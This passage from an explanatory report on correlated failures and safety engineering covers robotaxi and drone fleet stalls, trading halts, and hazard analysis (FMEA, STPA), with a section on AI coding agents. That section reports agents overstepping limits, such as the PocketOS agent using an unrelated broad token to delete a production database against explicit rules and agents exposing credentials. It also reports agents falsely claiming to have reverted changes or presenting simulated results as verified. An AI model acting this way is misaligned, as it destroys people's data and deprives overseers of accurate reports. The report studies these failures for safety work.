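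Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's transport regulator that signals began to fail at about noon, but its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

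Even a small share of long stops can matter in a city emergency. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but this seems to count each stop as a separate vehicle. The city also had trouble reaching Waymo for help. According to The Voice of San Francisco, an official told a hearing that the city called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

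In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, close to the 40 in the invented example. But nobody outside the company knows how many requests came in or how long each took, so it is impossible to say how closely Waymo's queue resembled the invented one. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies told a US senator how often their remote assistants intervene.

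The order in which operators answer requests may also matter. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary on the blackout, the legal scholar Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until another one does. Smith speculates that handling requests poorly could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of operators would cause, which would turn a common-mode failure into a feedback loop.

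Waymo addressed the cause of the December jam with an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. But *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that the following summer Waymo cars blocked San Francisco traffic after running out of charge. Many vehicles had again needed a shared resource at once, this time electricity.

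More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped together in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to traffic police cited in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside, and the cause remains unclear.

### The drones over Sydney

An aircraft cannot pull over. On 25 May 2026 about 1,000 drones took off for a light show over Cockle Bay in Sydney, and dozens soon fell. Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, puts the number at 89, including six that landed on boardwalks and a bridge. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) says the other 83 landed in the water and mentions no injuries.

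The operator, Skymagic, told DroneXL (2026) and other outlets that the radio environment changed unexpectedly after take-off and that the drones' position readings became less accurate, which triggered their automatic failsafe procedures. Skymagic said the interference wasn't deliberate. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau opened an investigation.

If this explanation is correct, the failsafe worked as intended. A drone that can no longer determine its position should stop flying before it drifts into a crowd or another drone. This rule brings down a single drone when only one is affected, but interference across a whole formation can bring down dozens at once, possibly over people. About nine in ten drones stayed up, so the interference evidently didn't affect them all equally. In an earlier Australian show, about 430 drones descended into Melbourne's Yarra River following technical trouble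 shortly after launch, according to Australia's Department of Infrastructure.

A fleet's failsafe therefore needs testing with many units using it at the same time. Stopping in the road has the same weakness as landing at once, because it is safe when a few vehicles do it but can block a city when hundreds do.

### Remedies and their costs

**Trading halts** interrupt a feedback loop so that slower participants can return before it completes thousands more rounds. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash is encouraging evidence that halts can work. The selling program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes afterwards, while the price was rising. The sale alone was therefore not enough to keep the price falling, and the pause may have ended the fall by interrupting the other traders' reactions. But this is one event, and buyers might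 have returned at those prices anyway.

Pauses also did harm that afternoon. Many firms' trading programs paused when prices moved abruptly, as their designers intended, and this removed buyers from the market for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values shortly before, including some at a penny. When firms pause separately instead of the whole market stopping, the remaining sellers have nobody to sell to. The SEC later introduced market-wide pauses in individual shares. Halts also keep out people with a legitimate need to trade, and may encourage others to sell early for fear of getting stuck.

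**Load shedding** means refusing some work so that the system can finish the rest. In the invented service, operators could refuse duplicates, empty the queue, or turn away enough users to bring demand below 500. If a cap let the software resend only one request in ten, the load could never exceed 1.1 times demand, and the service would recover from a freeze at any demand below about 909. But some users whose requests were lost would get an error.

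Amazon's outage offers the best evidence that shedding load helps, because the lease system made no progress until engineers did this, and then it recovered. The restarts happened at the same time, though, so nobody can separate the two effects. Many customer requests to start machines still failed after 5:28 a.m. because of the limits, which engineers only began to relax at 11:23.

For a fleet, shedding load means taking vehicles off the road before they need help. In the December blackout, Waymo waited to do this until about 55 minutes after requests surged and almost six hours after the first signals failed. It acted sooner in a storm on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that the company followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and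 another was disabled elsewhere. The disruption was far smaller than in December, but the events were too different for a fair comparison. Withdrawing the fleet also leaves people without transport when they may need it most. The cars need somewhere to go as well, and Waymo's own facilities lost power in the December blackout.

**Staggered updates** put new software on a few units first, so that a defect harms only those. Knight staggered its installation over several days from 27 July, but no orders used the new code until 1 August, when all eight servers received them. Staggering works only if the first units use the new software and somebody checks the results before updating the rest. Running old and new versions side by side also creates interactions that neither version has alone, as with Knight's flag, which meant different things to the old and new code.

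The method finds rare defects slowly. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each drive 10 hours a day, and an update introduces a defect that causes one failure per 10,000 hours of driving. If every vehicle had the update, the fleet would have three failures a day. In a trial on 30 vehicles, the first failure would take 33 days on average, and meanwhile the rest of the fleet would go without whatever the update fixed. A trial on 30 vehicles would also not have revealed the December jam, which required hundreds of vehicles.

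Diverse designs make it less likely that a single cause will disable every system. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of each system's failures have a shared cause, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses, or 50 times as often. Designers use different sensors, software or suppliers to reduce that shared fraction, but a blackout can still affect both systems, and their developers may have overlooked the same requirement.

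Two designs can also conflict, and the system then needs a rule for choosing between them. Uber's car in Tempe ran without Volvo's emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash, partly because it had no such rule.

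## AI agents that take irreversible actions

The trading and database programs in the previous section could take only the few kinds of action their developers had chosen. An AI agent built on a language model can take any action its tools and passwords allow, including actions nobody considered. When one of those actions destroys data, supervisors may have no sign of trouble until the data can no longer be recovered.

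### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers add a program, often called a harness, that connects the model to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. The harness runs a loop:

1. It sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a record of everything so far.
2. The model writes the next step, which may be a command for one of the tools.
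3. The harness runs the command.
4. It adds the result to the record and starts again, until the model reports that it has finished or a limit ends the run.

An agent's permissions determine what its commands can do. The harness may ask a person to approve certain commands. Outside services check credentials. For example, a program that sends requests through a service's interface (its API) may include a token, a string of characters that proves the request is authorised. The service checks the token but not the reason for the request.

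A written rule such as "never delete production data" makes a deletion less likely but does not prevent it, because the rule is only text the model reads and does not change the agent's permissions.

A supervisor who reads the agent's log sees each command only when the harness runs it, or later. If the command deletes something and the service has no undo, the time budget T is practically zero, however quickly the supervisor reads. Approving every command in advance would solve this, but an agent that issues one every 5 seconds would need 720 approvals an hour and would no longer be autonomous in the sense used here.

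Even very rare errors add up. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each issue 1,000 commands a day, and one command in 100,000 is both wrong and irreversible. On average, an agent then makes an irreversible error every two days, or every 20 days if the model is ten times more reliable.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers relied on. The company's founder, Crane, published an account about 30 hours later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Abdelwahab,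 a member of its staff.

The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to Crane, it set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent then sent a single request, which deleted the production database held on the volume, along with the backups.

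Railway users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately and without confirmation. Deployment scripts had always used the API this way.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

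Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The company keeps offsite backups for disasters, whether or not customers set up their own. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, and PocketOS could not have known this was possible while it was deciding what to do. First reports can therefore overstate permanent harm. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an early entry in an international incident database, lists "significant data loss" in an AI-written summary.

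Several links in the chain rest on Crane's word alone:

| Link | Whose account |
|---|---|
| A credential mismatch in staging set off the deletion | Crane |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Crane; Railway agrees, apparently relying on Crane |
| The agent found a token stored on the user's machine | Both |
| The file was unrelated, and the token was meant for web domains | Crane |
| The token gave access to the whole account | Both |
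| One request deleted the volume, with no undo | Both |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane |
| The backups were stored in the same volume | Crane, citing Railway's documentation |

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower token types that already existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

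When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The model's output from just before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post includes only the command. Anthropic had not answered Live Science's request for comment when the article appeared.

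### Deletions since April

Later reports are mostly less well documented. A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. As SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which point to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which held the earlier versions.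 The story comes from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

At a steady pace, that is about 470 files a second. Stopping the agent after 10 seconds would have saved roughly nine-tenths of the files, whereas stopping the PocketOS agent after its one request would have saved nothing.

In both cases, and at PocketOS if the agent's explanation is right, the agent treated live data as a test copy. Like MCAS, it acted on a wrong picture of the world. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the API treats them the same.

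The cause is less clear in a case from October. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a Swedish newspaper whose sources said that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The backup system had also failed, so the season had to be edited again from the raw footage, which survived. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both explanations could be true if, for example, a person gave the agent more access than it needed.

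Railway's own agent may also have deleted a customer's data. In an undated forum post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway user johanstivenrengifo reports asking the agent to analyse a connection error, after which it deleted the database and set up an empty one. Abdelwahab writes that this agent submits every destructive operation for the user's review. If both accounts are right, either the deletion happened before that safeguard was introduced or the user approved it without realising what it would do.

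Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such damage, and a count of known cases can't show how often agents do harm.

### What users report

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for patterns in a much larger collection of 16,586 "issues", the problem reports that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issues came from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which ones described safety failures and selected 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547. The study counted only harm from ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

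| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Deleted or destroyed something without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got round an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Falsely claimed to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |

An incident can appear in more than one row. In one incident, a developer told an agent to add code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely replied that it had reversed the change. A false report like this lengthens diagnosis because it leads the supervisor to rule out the real cause.

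Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 incidents critical, which they define as immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work. Together these 326 make up about 60% of the total.

That figure is a share of reported failures, and people are more likely to report severe ones. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures, of which 100 are severe. If users report 60% of the severe failures and 5% of the mild ones, the reports contain 60 severe failures and 45 mild ones. Severe failures then make up 57% of the reports but only 10% of all failures. The reviewers also discarded bugs that had no operational impact, which inflates the severe share further. Failures that nobody noticed are missing from the reports altogether.

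Over 65% of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that the danger grows with an agent's power to change things. The count alone doesn't support this, since bug fixing may be the most common use of agents. The severity ratings are somewhat better evidence because they don't depend directly on how common a task is. 68.4% of setup failures were high or critical, while more than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation were less serious.

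Most of these incidents happened between June 2025 and January 2026, and developers have since replaced the models involved. The later deletions show that the problem persists, but not whether it has become rarer.

### How an error survives inside a run

GitHub issues rarely include a full record of what the agent did. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead studied complete records of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on answering difficult questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure, then traced how it spread.

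In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 10-minute run, that would mean a fault just before the two-minute mark, which the agents then built on for nearly 7 minutes before the failure became visible. The fault was usually a bad decision or an invented fact that stayed in the agents' plan or notes.

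In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify some distances noted that they were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

Noticing a problem didn't help much. An agent or a checking tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the bad state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had led to the problem, so the same problem came back in another form.

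This last result sounds worse than it is, because the study describes how failed corrections go wrong but can't show how often corrections fail. All 95 runs had failed, and Wang and colleagues traced only faults that led to the failure. If an agent had completely corrected its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The 72% has a similar limit, since nobody counted how often agents in successful runs noticed and used such evidence.

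Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and no human repeated it to measure agreement. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues compared its answers with the step that human annotators had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step in 59% of the 88 runs, but in only 45% of the long ones. They need not match exactly, because a fault can arise before the decisive step.

The runs also took place in sandboxes, and in 92 of them no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. They show how a wrong belief lasts long enough to cause damage, but not the damage itself. Wang and colleagues illustrate the damage with a run from another collection, in which an agent at a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply.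 Restarting the agent would have cleared its mistaken belief but left the account renamed.

### Errors that become plausible text

Some agents run for months with nobody watching each step. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in one such system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. Wu, an independent researcher who designed and runs the system, included only incidents with a silent phase, in which something had failed but every automatic indicator looked normal. These phases lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

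In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary file name, but the surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer with a short "all is well" code when nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, so from then on the user received an empty reply to every message. Each component did what its designers intended, and the defect emerged almost entirely from their interaction.

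Four incidents followed a pattern Wu calls "fail-plausible", in which the system turns an internal error into believable output. In one, a malformed character in web text caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where the next step expected research notes. The language model, which was meant to find themes in those notes, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is an AI company), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Ordinary software might have crashed or displayed the error messages, and either would have alerted the user.

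The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, but the tests caught almost none of the silent failures. People reading the output as users discovered about 70% of them. Wu acknowledges that the tests' result is partly due to how the failures were counted, since a failure that a test caught would never have become a silent incident.

The long delays mostly have ordinary causes. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking a backup to an external drive, and no language model was involved. Wu noticed a problem before the 60 days were up and spent several weeks testing wrong explanations. The diagnostic tools were blocked too, and they returned empty results that looked normal. One of the four fail-plausible incidents also came partly from a simple script, which reported leftover headings as a finished review. All the incidents come from one system, and Wu classified them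 together with Claude, which had helped build the system and drafted the paper. The record leaves out failures that nobody has detected yet, so some may have lasted longer than 60 days.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that scans the assistant's output for signs of earlier fabrications and passes anything suspicious to a language model to judge. It detected all six known examples in a test set but none of four new patterns. It could not have detected 16 of 24 past incidents because they left no trace in the output. The program itself also failed silently ten times during development.

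### Instant damage and hidden damage

At PocketOS, the damage was done in seconds and Crane noticed within minutes. Faster detection would have changed very little, because the action was irreversible once the agent made the request. Only safeguards already in place could have helped, such as a token with narrower permissions, an undo period or a separate backup.

When damage stays hidden, supervisors have plenty of time to act but don't know they need to. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that a developer asked to set up cloud services for a small dataset. It chose an enterprise database at $375 a month and duplicated other services without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Faster detection was the only remedy needed in this case, since checking the bill after one month would have limited the loss to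 about $400.

The worst outcomes combine an unnoticed fault with an instant action. A backup that has stopped working does no harm until somebody needs it, but then the deletion of the original data becomes permanent. Suppose a company's backups fail once every two years and the fault goes unnoticed for 60 days. The backups are useless about 8% of the time, so roughly one deletion in 12 is permanent. If the company tests its backups daily and finds the fault within a day, only about one deletion in 730 is permanent. These figures assume that backup failures and deletions are independent, which they are not if the backups are stored with the data or the agent can delete both.

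### The model, the permissions or the infrastructure?

Crane blames the tools and the hosting more than the model. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the API, the tokens and the services that carry out deletions.

The model was still at fault in one sense, since a careful engineer would have asked before deleting anything. Developers can make such guesses rarer by training better models. But Crane was already using what he considered the best model on the market. As the example of the 50 agents shows, even a low error rate produces regular losses when agents issue enough commands.

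The harness can also be at fault. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files after a user had told it to run nothing. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to stop an agent from acting until the user approves its plan. Outsiders can easily mistake such a bug for bad judgement by the model. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 runs in one part of their data had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, yet the existing labels attributed the failure to one agent or another.

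Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine of 15 incidents to the model and six to the software around it. Even if those 15 were a random sample, the true share caused by the model could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

Railway's infrastructure had worked acceptably with the users it was designed for. Scripts sent deletion requests that an engineer had written on purpose, and people who used the dashboard had 48 hours to undo a mistake. Railway had not designed for an agent, which had a script's access and a person's freedom to improvise. This looks like Rushby's unanticipated interaction, but Railway could have anticipated it. Crane points out that the company had promoted its service for connecting AI agents the day before the deletion.

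Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as an admission of some culpability. The change doesn't settle who was to blame, because fixing any one of the failures would have prevented the incident. But like Boeing's limits on MCAS, the delay works regardless of what triggers the action, so it also protects against a careless person or a stolen token.

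A delay helps only with actions a service can hold back or reverse. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that, while debugging an authorisation error, searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and used them in a request that exposed them in an outside company's logs. The developer could replace the credentials but could not undo the disclosure. A 48-hour delay also doesn't help with a mistake that takes weeks to notice. For disclosures and mistakes that are noticed late, much still depends on the model's judgement and on somebody checking its work.

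## What hazard analysis misses and how it has been extended

Railway could have foreseen that an agent would one day send its API a mistaken deletion request. Engineers look for such dangers through hazard analysis, a systematic search before deployment for the ways a system could cause harm. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) notes that most hazard analysis tools are 50 to 70 years old. Their inventors assumed that accidents begin when a component fails or drifts out of its normal range.

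### Starting from broken parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide the system into components, list each one's function and the ways it could fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the whole system (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*). They usually also score each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

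A fault tree works down from one unwanted event. Analysts ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and join the causes with AND and OR gates. If two causes are independent and have small probabilities p₁ and p₂, an OR gate gives a probability of about p₁ + p₂ and an AND gate gives p₁ × p₂.

In an invented example, a tank's pump fails to stop on one day in 1,000, and its relief valve is stuck on one day in 100. The tank bursts if both happen together, which a fault tree puts at one day in 100,000. A second valve lowers this to one in 10 million, provided the valves fail independently. But the tree has no branch for a tank that bursts while the pump and valves all work as specified.

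Something like this happened in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. As Leveson recounts it, operators were restarting a reactor by warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and gave off gas. Liquid in a separation vessel then rose too high, so the automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep the liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The safety devices all worked as designed, but the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

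FMEA can include such cases. An analyst can enter "closes while gas needs to escape" as a failure of the outlet, and Sulaman and colleagues describe a version for software that treats incorrect behaviour as a failure. But the analyst has to think of the situation first. Going through the parts one at a time gives little help with that, because whether the outlet should close depends on the situation.

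### The 737 MAX safety assessment

Analysts can also identify a hazard and then underestimate it. Boeing knew that MCAS might push the nose down when it shouldn't. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the company assessed that hazard before the two crashes.

Boeing tested MCAS too narrowly. In a flight simulator, its engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and pilots assessed the result. The pilots could recognise the problem from the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column and the dropping nose. Boeing wanted to study their response to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also have set off the shaking column and the alerts for disagreeing airspeed and altitude. The simulator pilots therefore faced a single problem with fairly clear symptoms,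 but the accident crews had to find it among several misleading alarms.

Boeing also rated the hazard too low, as "major", which is above only "minor" and below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard would rarely occur and might reduce the pilots' control, remove some redundancy or add to their workload. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. After Boeing decided in 2016 to revise MCAS for flight at low speeds, pilots reevaluated the hazard in a simulator, but the rating stayed the same.

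The rating depended on the pilots rescuing the aircraft. Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure;
- countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- the pilot would immediately relieve heavy control forces by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions;
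- trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for the failure.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Under them, detection and diagnosis take up almost none of the time budget. The NTSB found that the crews of both accident flights, and of the Lion Air flight before the first accident, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

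The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that relied on an immediate and correct pilot response, accounting for all the alerts that could sound together, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners and to notify foreign regulators of the problem. The remaining recommendations were to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into FAA rules, and to set standards for cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first, then require such systems.

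According to the NTSB, a joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The recommendations deal with the rescue assumption and the missing alerts but leave the rating scheme in place, so a hazard can still get too little scrutiny if its first rating is wrong.

### STPA, step by step

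Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to treat safety as a matter of control. In her view, a loss occurs when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. The method has four steps, set out in the standard manual, *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

A hypothetical company lets an AI agent free up storage space. The agent can list storage volumes, take snapshots (copies) of them and delete them. A separate retention program deletes snapshots that nobody seems to need. An engineer gives the agent its task, reads its log and can stop it.

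The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes the company cannot accept. Here these are customers losing data for good (L1) and customers being unable to use the service (L2). Next come the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions turn out badly enough:

- H1: data that somebody needs has no recoverable copy.
- H2: a live service has no working storage.

A hazard can be restated as a constraint that prevents it. H1, for example, becomes the constraint that the system must always keep a recoverable copy of data that somebody needs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints this way for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

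The second step is to draw the control structure, which sets out who can command what and what they learn in return.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Sets the agent's task and permissions; stops the agent | The agent's log |
| Agent | Takes snapshots; deletes volumes | List of volumes; result of each command |
| Retention program | Deletes snapshots | List of snapshots and their volumes |

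Each controller also has a process model, which is its current representation of whatever it controls. An engineer's process model is a mental picture, and a program's may be a few stored values.

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. The method supplies standard prompts for this. For "delete volume", they might write:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
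|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves obsolete volumes in place while storage fills up | H2 |
| Given | The agent deletes a volume that a live service is using | H2, and H1 if there is no copy |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes an old volume before anyone has verified the new copy | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A bulk clean-up runs on past the volumes the engineer approved | H1, H2 |

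Deleting too little can cause harm as well, which an analyst who thinks only about dangerous deletions may overlook.

In the last step, the analysts look for causal scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. One common cause is a false process model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The computer receives a touchdown signal, wrongly registers the craft as landed and disables the thrusters in mid-air. The storage agent could make a similar error if a volume named "test-copy" has been serving customers since last week and the list of volumes doesn't show what each one is for.

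In a second scenario, two programs lose data by following sensible rules, without any false information or broken part. The agent may delete a volume only if the volume has a verified snapshot. The retention program deletes any snapshot whose volume no longer exists, because these are usually left over from abandoned projects. The agent finds a verified snapshot of the volume holding last year's invoices and deletes the volume. That night the retention program deletes the snapshot. An engineer who reads the agent's log finds a correct check followed by a permitted deletion.

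The engineer is a controller too, so the analysts also ask what happens if the engineer doesn't stop the agent in time. If a deletion takes one second, the engineer never will, so the analysts can't count the engineer as a safeguard and have to write requirements for other parts of the system. The storage service could hold every deletion for 48 hours, and the retention program could keep the last copy of anything until a person confirms that nobody needs it.

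Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose turning such requirements into rules that software can enforce on an agent's data flows and sequences of tool calls, partly so that users have to confirm fewer actions. One rule might allow the invented agent to delete a volume only after verifying a copy made since the data last changed. This would prevent some of the unsafe deletions in the table, but it wouldn't save the invoices, because the retention program is not one of the agent's tools.

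### Comparisons with older methods

Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same car system, which warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They report 13 hazards that both methods found, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found, and conclude that the methods give similar results. However, their list of matches shows 11 STPA hazards with no FMEA counterpart. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries.

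An analyst who used only STPA or only FMEA would have missed about a third of the hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes, and none of the hazards that only FMEA found arose from interactions between components. Neither method found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human interaction, though its first safeguard is a warning to the driver.

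Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues the best comparison. Experts had examined the plant's design with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which people go through a plant asking what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature deviated from its intended value. They produced 436 actions, but none covered a missing requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that knew nothing of the fire then applied STPA, using only information from before the plant started up. It found the causes of the fire with less than half the people and time.

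This is impressive for a blind test, but the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so STPA could only match HAZOP or do better. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 mailing-list debate about a similar comparison in aviation, one contributor notes that people commonly respond to such results by saying that any doctoral student can improve a technique until it does better on a given example. The contributor argues instead that if many papers give examples of what the traditional method misses, relying on that method very probably does risk missing things.

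Leveson, who created STPA and so has a stake in the results, says that very few scientific studies compare it with HAZOP, and that the published ones often compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners. The evidence so far supports using STPA alongside an older method more strongly than it supports replacing one with the other.

### Analysts, probabilities and completeness

STPA depends heavily on the people doing it. If the invented company's analysts had left the retention program out of the control structure, no later step would have added it. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) acknowledge that different analysts may draw different structures, but they did not test how much this changes the results. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) presents a more formal way to write scenarios, because beginners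 can get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

Using a language model for hazard analysis creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, doctored system descriptions that steer the analysis, and reports emailed with unresolved errors.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson judges risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, and Sulaman and colleagues note that the method has no step for ranking hazards. A company with 60 scenarios and the money to address ten can't use STPA to choose which ten. A fault tree would give it probabilities, but these are hard to justify for design mistakes, which don't occur at random the way bearing failures do.

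One advantage of omitting ratings is that nobody can neglect a hazard because of its low score. The Finnish research centre VTT includes an extension for prioritising results in its STPA guide, and any such ranking brings the danger back. When Sulaman and colleagues added severity ratings to their STPA results, they called a missing collision warning "negligible" because they expected the automatic brakes to prevent the crash, much as Boeing had relied on pilots.

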